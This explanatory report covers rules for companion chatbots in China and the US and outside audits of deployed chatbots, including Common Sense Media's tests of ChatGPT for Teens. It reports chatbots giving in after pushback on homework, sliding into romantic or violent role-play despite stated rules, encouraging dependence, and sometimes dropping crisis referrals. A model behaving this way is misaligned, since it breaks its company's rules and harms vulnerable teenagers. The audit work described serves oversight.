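Tencent removed the feature from its assistant Yuanbao on June 30. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove user-created characters from Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps. The assistants themselves kept running. All three companies took away features that the rule allows for adults, but ByteDance continued to offer such characters in Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and directed Doubao's users there.

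Uncertainty about the rules explains part of this. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that regulators had not yet published detailed standards, so developers didn't know how to comply. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice mentioned only a "product adjustment". It also cites an industry observer who said the companies might also want to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. If the characters earned little, even a small legal risk would have been enough reason to drop them.

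The fines are too small to explain the withdrawals. Regulators can fine a company that refuses to correct a violation up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. But they can also suspend new registrations and order a company to stop the service. Doubao grew from about 345 million monthly users in March to 382 million in June, about 12 million a month. If regulators had stopped Doubao from registering new users because of its companions, ByteDance would have lost far more than $30,000.

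Moving the characters to Maoxiang keeps much of that risk away from the main product. It is an inference that this was the reason for the move, but analysts quoted by Lv expected other firms to move risky companion features into standalone apps too.

Users who moved did not necessarily find stronger protection. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the rule took effect, still said only that the app "may" require age verification. Minor mode leaves only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's ID or phone number. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The rule changed the largest companies' products first, and some of their most attached users may have moved to apps that regulators watch less closely.

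### How users reacted

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some users uninstalled the apps in protest or uploaded their old chats to other apps to recreate their partners. Others urged people to call the authorities and the companies, while some parents were relieved.

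Many people suspected that the government wanted women to give up AI partners and have children. The news reports contain no evidence of this. The rule also encourages companies to develop companionship for elderly people, so it does not treat every emotional bond with a chatbot as a problem.

One user's experience supports both the regulators and their critics. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen who built a Doubao character from recordings of her ex-boyfriend's voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said the chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, but also that she would be "very willing to pay" to have the feature back.

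The rule banned virtual partners for minors, not for adults like Chen. One 15-year-old in Shanghai told The Information that she saw her Doubao companion as family, "even as a lover". Some users proposed that the companies verify real names or charge for access instead of removing the feature for everyone. Either measure could have kept some minors out, though a child using an adult's ID would still get through.

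Alibaba shut the characters down on July 15, while ByteDance gave users until October 15 to save their data before it deleted everything. The rule requires advance notice but sets no minimum period. Chen Yu, a doctoral student in Shanghai who studies AI companionship, wants companies to let users save memories and move their characters. Doubao's users could recreate a character on Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers are not connected, so many doubted that the character would be the same.

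### What California and New York require

American laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide, disclosure and children, and largely do not restrict romance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires every companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It also requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* summarises the other duties, which are to notify users that they are talking to a machine.

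| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play with a minor | Banned | Not banned | Not addressed |
| Inducing emotional dependence in adults | Banned | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, for everyone |
| User in danger of self-harm | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services |
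| Who can take action | Regulators | Injured users | State attorney general |
| Financial penalty | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

California's protection against sexual content is narrow. For users known to be minors, companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Neither provision applies when a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot to play a boyfriend who has missed them all day. OpenAI's restriction on romantic role-play with teenagers therefore goes further than this law requires, so the company must have another reason for it, such as fear of lawsuits or concern for its reputation or for the teenagers.

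The word "known" also gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors, since a company that never estimates ages has fewer minors it must remind and protect. A company that predicts ages, as OpenAI does, may take on extra duties, although the law does not specify whether a prediction counts as knowledge.

Companies may also disagree with regulators about which products the laws cover. California's definition includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, unless an exemption applies. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects uncertainty about general-purpose chatbots to continue. New York's definition is narrower. According to Rijo, it covers systems that remember users across sessions, ask them unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. If all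 three are necessary, a company could avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. That might make the chatbot less clingy, but it would free the company from the duty to detect suicidal thoughts.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. Like OpenAI's count of police referrals, that number alone will be hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean good detection or many users in distress. Oregon and Washington will go further on manipulation from January 1, 2027. According to Just Security, their laws target reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only when the user is a minor.

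### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested their chatbots' safety as companions, limited harm to children and informed parents of the risks. By August 2026 the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. It may still have influenced the companies, since none of them would want to tell a regulator that it had run no tests, but outsiders can't observe that effect.

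States can also use laws that don't deal with companion chatbots. Rijo reports, for example, that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. A company that complies with every companion law can still face a case like this if it lets users create characters who claim to be doctors.

Litigation had its clearest effects before any settlement or through a judge's order. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors before it settled with the families, so the settlement can't have caused the change, though the prospect of paying damages may have. The New Mexico order restricting Meta's chatbots may not survive the company's planned appeal, but while it stands, Meta can't pay instead of complying.

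### App stores, payment companies and insurers

China has made app stores part of its enforcement. Before listing a companion app, a store must check that the developer has completed the required safety assessment and filings. It must also act against apps that break the rules, for example by rejecting, suspending or removing them. A developer willing to risk a $15,000 fine may still be unable to reach customers. The smaller apps that kept running after July 15 may have done so because the checks are incomplete or because their developers had completed the paperwork.

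App stores' age ratings provide weak protection. Rijo cites a count by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, which found that 2,589 of 4,346 companion apps (60%) had ratings that made them accessible to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 of them were rated 4+, a category meant for apps with no objectionable material. Of 306 apps available on both major stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's. Developers declare these ratings themselves, so a permissive app can reach children without changing what its chatbot says.

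App stores can demand stricter limits, but they have a commercial reason to be slow about it because they usually take a share of subscription revenue. SpaceX has warned investors that it could lose sales through some partners, but this is not a case of a partner forcing a change to Grok.

The same caution applies to payment companies and insurers. A payment company could cut off an app's subscription income within a day, and an insurer could refuse to cover harm from romantic role-play. Either threat would give a small developer a strong reason to tighten its rules. But showing that this pressure had changed a chatbot's limits would require a case in which a developer altered its product because a payment company or insurer demanded it.

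### Is legal risk just another cost?

In the earlier invented example, allowing sexual role-play brought a company $24 million a year. If a law forbade it and carried New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day, a full year of violations would cost about $5.5 million, leaving the company $18.5 million ahead. For a romantic app earning $1.5 million a year, roughly the average implied by Rijo's figures, the same penalty would use up a year's income in about 100 days. A fixed fine therefore deters small developers more than large ones.

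The duties New York actually imposes cost companies much less than a ban on sexual role-play would. Few subscribers will cancel because of a notice every three hours, so even a modest fine should make most companies show it. But the same fine would do little to stop a practice that earned a large company tens of millions.

Damages grow with the number of people harmed, so a large company can't outgrow them as it can a fixed fine. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in $120 a year, while a single violation of California's law can cost the company at least $1,000 plus the user's legal fees. If more than 12% of subscribers each won one such claim in a year, the company would owe more than all of its subscribers had paid. But users have to show that they were injured, and people who love their companion chatbot are unlikely to sue its maker. Damages therefore put more pressure on companies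 to prevent harm that families discover, such as a suicide, than a slow withdrawal from friends.

A ban differs from a fine because the company can't pay to continue. Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play in the month of Italy's order, two years before the fine, so the fine could explain the removal only if Luka expected it. China's largest companies likewise withdrew their companion chatbots before regulators could have fined anyone under the new rule. Chinese regulators can also summon a company's legal representative in person after a serious incident, which may worry an executive even if the company can easily afford a fine.

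The claim that legal risk is just another commercial incentive therefore holds best for fines and damages. But companies respond commercially even to a ban. ByteDance, for example, could send its users to another of its own apps.

Bans can also lead companies to remove more than the law requires, which hurts adults who valued the service. A company considers its users' loss only to the extent that it loses income. Doubao's characters seem to have been free. If a million adults each valued theirs at $10 a month, together they lost $120 million a year in value, while ByteDance lost no subscription income. Charging for the characters, as some users suggested, would have given the company a reason to find a legal way to keep them, but also a reason to keep people like Chen attached.

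## Do deployed chatbots follow their companies' published rules?

Companies often respond to legal pressure by publishing stricter rules, but a rule protects people only if the chatbot follows it. Outsiders can check whether it does by running test conversations and grading the replies.

### From a written rule to a score

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against three published sets of rules. They split OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, including an instruction to be rationally optimistic. For each statement, they used GPT-4.1 to invent situations in which the rule would matter, such as a student wanting encouragement after failing an exam, and to write messages that such a user might send. They kept 20 messages per statement and gave them to every model. Another language model then judged whether each reply complied.

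Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each graded their own replies against their company's rules. Anthropic's model rated 82% of its replies compliant, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, so its score is weak evidence about Gemini. The researchers chose messages that would produce both good and bad replies, so these percentages don't measure how often the models break rules in ordinary use.

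An auditor also has to estimate error. If a model complies at a rate *p* on *n* messages, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). OpenAI's 76% on 920 messages has a margin of about 3 percentage points. At the same rate, the margin for a single statement tested with 20 messages is about 19 points, so the audit measures overall compliance much more precisely than compliance with any one rule.

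Grading adds errors that this formula leaves out, and a low score may reflect an unclear rule. One statement in the Model Spec tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life, and Ahmed and colleagues blamed the rule's wording. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem using over 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values. It linked the requests on which models disagreed most to flaws in the Model Spec.

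### What a test can miss

Ahmed and colleagues used the developer interface, which lets outside software send messages directly to a model. This makes it easy to run thousands of tests, but it bypasses the consumer app's system prompt, age prediction and some of its filters. Such a test would miss ChatGPT for Teens entirely, which is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate model. An auditor who uses the app itself can test all of these together, but usually can't tell which caused a failure.

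Single-message tests can overstate compliance because a chatbot may refuse a request at first and then give in when the user persists. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how a Business Insider reporter posing as a 15-year-old asked ChatGPT for Teens, in its launch week, for an essay on *The Crucible* that was due the next day. It refused, then wrote a 608-word "model essay" after slight pushback. OpenAI told the reporter that the feature was only just rolling out.

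### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised stronger built-in protections and more controls for parents. It said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who linked their account to their child's would receive alerts in high-risk situations, which now included eating disorders. Students who wanted finished homework would see reminders to use Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers.

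Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that promotes sensible use of digital media, tested these promises through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts, on free and paid accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, some linked to a parent. For the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts called for a crisis resource.

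OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version didn't necessarily cause any difference between them. The institute also didn't measure how often its graders agreed with each other. The institute receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), but it still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk".

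According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, that rating combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is, and requires a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The 95% threshold is the institute's standard, not OpenAI's, so the rating doesn't measure compliance, and ChatGPT could fail the assessment without breaking a published rule.

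### Five reported failures and OpenAI's reply

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports five areas of failure, which match those in the institute's summary.

| Area | What OpenAI said | What the institute found |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | Linked parents get alerts in high-risk situations | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, in chats of up to an hour |
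| Crisis support | ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics | No crisis resource for 26% of the prompts that needed one |
| Friend-like talk | ChatGPT should not imply feelings or encourage dependence | Replies mostly the same as before the launch |
| Study mode | Reminders redirect students who want finished homework | With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments |
| Age prediction | Accounts that seem to belong to minors get the teen version | No adult account switched in a week, even when testers said they were 13 |

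**Parental alerts.** OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account to a teenager's takes about three hours, but it added this to a help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but didn't publish how many. If there were 12 accounts and all had finished linking, a system that sent an alert in 22% of such chats would still have about a 5% chance of sending none. If only four had finished, a system that sent an alert in 53% of chats would have about the same chance of sending none. The test is good evidence against a reliable alert system only if most of the accounts had finished linking.

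The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, because only accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks produced any. But those accounts had also had plenty of time to finish linking. A linking delay doesn't explain why one of them produced only two alerts after the launch, despite 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource. OpenAI may be avoiding repeated alerts about the same child, though it hasn't published its criteria.

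On the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share offering any resource, including a doctor or therapist, fell from 77% to 74%, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. With 201 prompts in each round, chance alone could move either of the first two figures by up to about 9 points, so the fall in hotline mentions is probably real, but the fall in resources of any kind may not be.

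OpenAI told Axios that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true if ChatGPT now shows more hotlines to teenagers who don't need them. The institute found a similar problem with ADHD: ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts that didn't call for one.

When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. The institute's standard is strict, and it objects even to phrases like "I understand" because they imply a mental state. But telling a worried teenager that they don't have to stop comes close to encouraging the dependence OpenAI said it would avoid.

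Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats start in Study mode, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting a tag from the message. OpenAI said it chose this design deliberately after consulting teenagers and education experts, and the institute acknowledged that OpenAI's help page described the feature accurately. The safeguard is weak, but it doesn't break a published rule. The homework reminder is closer to a broken promise. It appeared in 91% of the tests with Study mode off, yet ChatGPT completed every assignment, up from about 80% before the launch.

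OpenAI said its age-prediction system can take up to two weeks to produce an estimate, so the institute's seven-day test was too short to show that the system doesn't work. In the meantime, OpenAI gives users some extra protections, but they are weaker than those in the teen version. This is hard to reconcile with its stated rule of applying the stricter settings when a user's age is unclear, because the age of someone who repeatedly says they are 13 is at least unclear.

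### Romance without a request

A sixteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT for Teens to play their boyfriend will probably get a refusal. In the institute's full report, ChatGPT refused every prompt that openly asked for romantic or sexual role-play. But when testers spoke as a partner would without first asking for role-play, with questions like "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the partner. A teenager could therefore get romantic role-play by starting the conversation that way.

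The tests of violent role-play found a clearer violation. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid first-person violent role-play even when it isn't graphic. ChatGPT told one tester that it would keep a shooting at a carnival non-graphic, then narrated the scene as a father protecting his daughter. In another test, it refused to play a scene with a gun but began playing it in the next sentence. A grader looking only for a refusal would have marked that reply as compliant.

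### What chatbots do after a user declines help

Chatbots can also follow the same basic safety rule and behave very differently. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, and the researchers recorded whether the chatbot recommended outside help again.

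Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, and 99.7% of the time it did so in its first reply. The chatbots differed in how often they returned to the recommendation after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.3% of conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99.3%.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help after a refusal | Asked about the user's safety after a refusal | Recommended help again after the subject changed |
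|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% of replies | 2.0% of replies | 99.3% of conversations |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |

Gemini kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply. It usually stopped recommending help after the first refusal, but often recommended it again once the subject had changed. Gemini would look like the safest chatbot from the final column alone, which doesn't show how rarely it asked about danger. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it.

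Companies that all aim to direct people in crisis to help have built chatbots that behave very differently. If a law or policy requires only a referral, the company's training choices determine how the chatbot handles the rest of the conversation. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established how persistently a chatbot should urge someone to seek help. They see little justification for giving up as soon as a user says no, but repeating the same advice ten times may not help either.

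Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The differences between companies don't fit a commercial explanation well, even though this behaviour could benefit a company that profits from users' attachment. All four Claude models were among the least persistent in recommending outside help, although Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and carries no ads. The most persistent model came from Google, which earns much of its income from advertising.

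The study used the developer interface without a system prompt, so the companies' own apps may behave differently. The simulated user had no stated age or history and always declined in the same words. The comparison is still useful because every model received the same script. Newer versions gave up sooner than the ones they replaced, so one test can't show how a company's later models behave.

### Companion apps and their own terms

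Public assessments of companion chatbots have focused on whether they are safe for minors. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that Character.AI, Nomi and Replika posed unacceptable risks to users under 18. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok, which includes companions, was poor at identifying users under 18 and frequently generated sexual material.

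Neither assessment measured compliance with the companies' terms, which would require different tests. Nomi and Replika state that their services are for adults, so an auditor would first check whether a minor can open an account. Grok is open to users aged 13 and over and carries a warning about sexual situations, so a sexual reply to a 15-year-old could be harmful without contradicting the warning. A company with permissive terms can pass a compliance test more easily than one with strict terms, even if its product is more dangerous.

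### What companies disclose, and what outsiders can't check

Companies mostly publish counts of their own enforcement actions, such as Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts in six months and OpenAI's 200 or more police referrals in a quarter. These counts don't include the violations the companies missed. To estimate those, a company could have people review a random sample of the conversations that its software didn't flag. If the reviewers found 5 violations in 10,000 conversations, a company with a billion unflagged conversations would have missed about 500,000 violations. Outsiders can't make this estimate because they don't have access to the conversations.

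The institute credits OpenAI with publishing its rules for users under 18 and committing to report tests of them in its system cards. But OpenAI hasn't published safety data for the individual features of ChatGPT for Teens, so parents and researchers can't check how many serious disclosures lead to an alert, how long alerts take or how many are mistaken. The institute also wants OpenAI to let families confirm that the teen protections are active. At present, ChatGPT may acknowledge that a user is 13 while the account still has adult settings, which could mislead a parent reading the chat.

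### Why a failed audit doesn't establish a motive

A chatbot can break a rule because the rule is unclear, the feature is unfinished, a classifier made a mistake, or the company caused one problem while trying to fix another. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the most serious mental health prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. After the launch, only 13% did. Follow-up questions also keep people talking, so a company that only wanted longer chats would have kept them. OpenAI may have cut them to make ChatGPT less engaging and lost the safety checks by accident.

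Other results are also hard to attribute to revenue. The institute saw no ads on the free accounts it registered to 13-year-olds, so OpenAI kept the promise that most directly costs it income on those accounts. ChatGPT often recommended products to these accounts, with prices and links, but the institute didn't report that anyone had paid for the recommendations. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app displayed a request for the tester to rate it on the App Store. Good ratings help OpenAI's business, but it is more likely that nobody had built a way to suppress the request than that someone chose to show it at that moment.

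Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Axios that the August launch felt more like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering work to support it. The dates give this some support. OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts on August 18 but didn't release them until September 10, so for three weeks it got credit for a protection that parents didn't yet have. But software companies often announce features before every user has them, and the delay alone can't show whether OpenAI wanted good publicity or had underestimated the work.

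## Do restrictions last after a chatbot is released?

An audit describes a chatbot only as it was during the weeks of the test. The company may later rewrite a rule, or release a new model that follows it less closely. The same model may also behave differently after weeks of conversation with one person. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, other people can retrain it. A restriction may last through some of these changes but not others. For example, OpenAI's written standards for teenagers stayed in place through the autumn of 2026, while one of its new models did much worse on the company's own test of those standards.

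### Which written rules loosened and which tightened

Companies have revised their rules in both directions, sometimes in the same document.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policy, January 2024 | Removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses | Barred custom chatbots devoted to romantic companionship |
| OpenAI Model Spec, February 2025 | Allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts | – |
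| Anthropic usage policy, September 2025 | Allowed campaign content that neither deceives nor targets voters | Explicitly banned using Claude to attack computers and networks |
| OpenAI Model Spec, December 2025 | – | Added principles for users under 18 |
| OpenAI usage policy, November 2026 | No rule against romance between an adult and a chatbot | Advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses |

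Some of the wording in the last row may date from versions between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 rule on romance applied only to chatbots that users built and shared through OpenAI's store, so its absence from the current policy is a smaller change than it looks.

Most of the looser rules let companies serve customers who were already interested, such as armed forces, political consultants and adults who wanted erotica. The stricter ones mainly concern children and computer attacks, where a ban costs little revenue and a scandal could cost a lot. This pattern is consistent with commercial motives, but also with companies replacing crude bans with narrower ones. Anthropic said that its blanket ban on campaign content had hindered policy research and civic education, which is plausible, since a model can't easily help a student analyse a campaign speech if it avoids the whole subject. OpenAI still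 forbids political campaigning, so demand from campaigns has not been enough to change every company's rule.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025 to give adults more freedom, and in December it added a commitment "to put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals", as quoted by Dataconomy. The two revisions are compatible. A company that can't tell adults from minors has to choose one rule for both, but once OpenAI could estimate users' ages, it could loosen the rule for adults and tighten it for minors.

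OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. This standard is stricter for adults than American law, and by following it OpenAI gives up some of the engagement that encouraging dependence would bring.

A rule can also stay the same on paper without having much effect. OpenAI's Model Spec has permitted erotica since February 2025, but ChatGPT's adult mode never launched. Replika, by contrast, removed erotic roleplay and restored it for existing users within two months. OpenAI has changed its advertising rules much more often than its rules on romance. Tracking such changes requires the old versions. OpenAI keeps dated copies of the Model Spec online, but not every platform publicly archives its terms.

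### What OpenAI's safety score measures

Each new model has to learn the restrictions again, at least in part, so a change of model can weaken a rule that nobody has edited. OpenAI's system cards provide the longest public series of scores for how well models follow their restrictions. For most categories, OpenAI collects difficult conversations based on real use, has the model reply, and has another language model judge whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that don't, so a score of 0.91 means a failure rate of 9%.

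OpenAI picks cases that its earlier models handled badly, so a 9% failure rate on the test doesn't mean 9% of ordinary conversations go wrong. It also tests the model without the outer filters that ChatGPT uses. The score therefore measures how well the restriction holds in the model itself, which helps in judging training but not in estimating what users see.

The grader applies OpenAI's own rules, so relaxing a rule would improve the score. A worse score therefore means that the model follows the rule less closely or that the test has become harder, not that OpenAI has loosened its written rule.

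OpenAI's series of scores on emotional reliance began in October 2025, when it reported a large improvement in ChatGPT's default model, to a failure rate of 2.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card, was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. The table gives failure rates for the categories closest to romance.

| Model | Sexual content, general test | Sexual content, under-18 test | Emotional reliance, under-18 test |
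|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 11.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.4% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | – | 9.6% | 26.6% |

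All the figures down to August come from the same card, so OpenAI means them to be compared. But it warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change, and that warning applies to the last two rows.

### Gains and losses from one model to the next

The restriction on sexual content became more effective and then weakened within a few months. The May update of GPT-5.5 Instant cut failures on the general test from 16.4% to 1.1%, but by August they had risen to 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol did significantly worse than the June model on both sexual content and gore. In the narrower category of sexual content involving minors, failures rose from 0.9% in May to 6.1% in June and 7.8% with Sol, though OpenAI found no significant difference between the last two.

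While Sol was getting worse on the general test of sexual content, its failure rate on the under-18 version fell slightly, from 3.8% to 2.9%. OpenAI had trained it on extra safety data for teenagers, which may explain the difference. Restrictions that a company trains separately can apparently change separately, so a good score on the under-18 test is weak evidence of how the model responds to adults.

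OpenAI's under-18 tests may be small. The company reported no statistically significant differences on them between the August models and their predecessors, even though the failure rate on eating disorders fell from 36.5% with the June model to 19.2% with Sol. A gap that large would normally be significant if each model had answered more than about 50 separate conversations, but OpenAI doesn't give the number. If the tests are this small, a restriction could weaken noticeably before the company could distinguish the change from chance.

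OpenAI also released the August models despite one clear regression. In simulated conversations where a language model plays a persistent user, failures on self-harm rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol, an increase OpenAI called statistically significant. The company said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real traffic, and promised to keep monitoring. That evidence is relevant because real users matter more than simulated ones, but its value depends on the size of the trial, which OpenAI didn't disclose. If a bad reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a tripling would mean three bad replies instead of one in a trial of 10,000, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. In a trial of a million, it would mean 300 instead of 100.

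OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, most clearly on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had built the teenage safety training into Astra's post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text.

A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measured how helpfully Astra answered legitimate requests. It reported that Astra improved at both, giving safer replies to harmful requests and refusing fewer harmless ones. This is evidence that not every restriction loses the company satisfied users. Better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake.

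OpenAI changed the measurement at the same time. It renamed the score "safe completion rate" and said it had assessed the under-18 results "with U18 protections in place", whereas the August card described testing without system-level safeguards. If the September protections included any such safeguards, part of Astra's advantage over Sol's August scores would come from the test conditions. Comparing Astra with Sol within the September card avoids this problem if OpenAI tested both in the same way.

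### GPT-6 Luna's scores for teenagers

The largest recorded fall came a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content for users under 18, compared with 0.984 for August's GPT-5.6 Luna. The failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. The score on emotional reliance fell from 0.927 to 0.734, so more than a quarter of the replies broke the standard.

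If each test again had about 50 conversations, the sexual content result would mean roughly five failures instead of one, which could be due to chance. The emotional reliance result would mean about thirteen failures instead of four, which probably isn't due to chance. If each test had several hundred conversations, both changes would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI's explanation was that the test is oversensitive to nicknames and leaves out an extra classifier. The point about nicknames is reasonable, since a grader looking for signs of attachment might mark down a harmless reply that calls a teenager "champ". But the older model failed the same kind of test only 7.3% of the time. For nicknames to explain the rise, GPT-6 Luna must use them much more than its predecessor did, or OpenAI must have made the test stricter about them. If the new model does use more nicknames, that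 is a change in how it talks to teenagers, and whether it matters depends on whether it says "champ" or "darling". OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many of the failures involved nothing worse than a nickname.

How much the classifier improves on the earlier protection depends on whether the older model already had it. If it catches 80% of the sexual replies that break the policy, the new model's failure rate on the hard cases would fall from 9.6% to about 1.9%, close to the older model's 1.6%. Users would then be about as well protected as before if OpenAI added the classifier to make up for the weaker model. But if the older model already had the same classifier, its failure rate would have been about 0.3%, and the new model would still let through six times as many of these replies.

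Filters also work poorly against emotional reliance. Software can recognise explicit text fairly easily, but whether a sentence like "I'm always here for you" is harmful may depend on the conversation.

Outside tests don't yet resolve the question. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up, but it last updated that assessment on the day the October card came out, so it almost certainly tested earlier models. OpenAI has at least kept publishing results for teenagers. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 to cover GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes an under-18 section.

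### Why a restriction might weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it

Cost may have contributed to GPT-6 Luna's scores. Luna is smaller than Astra, and smaller models are generally cheaper to run. In August, OpenAI gave the larger Sol to Plus and Pro subscribers and a new default model, apparently Luna, to Free and Go users. A company that earns little from each free user has good reason to serve them a cheap model. If GPT-6 Luna is now the default for those users, and if most teenagers use free accounts, its scores matter more for teenagers than Astra's do. But size alone can't explain the fall in scores, because August's Luna was also small and failed the under-18 test of sexual content less often than the larger Sol.

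Users' demand for a warmer chatbot is another possible cause. Subscribers protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model, and a friendlier tone could easily produce more nicknames and more failures on emotional reliance. But no public evidence links the October scores to a decision to make the model friendlier, and OpenAI may instead have included fewer training examples about teenagers.

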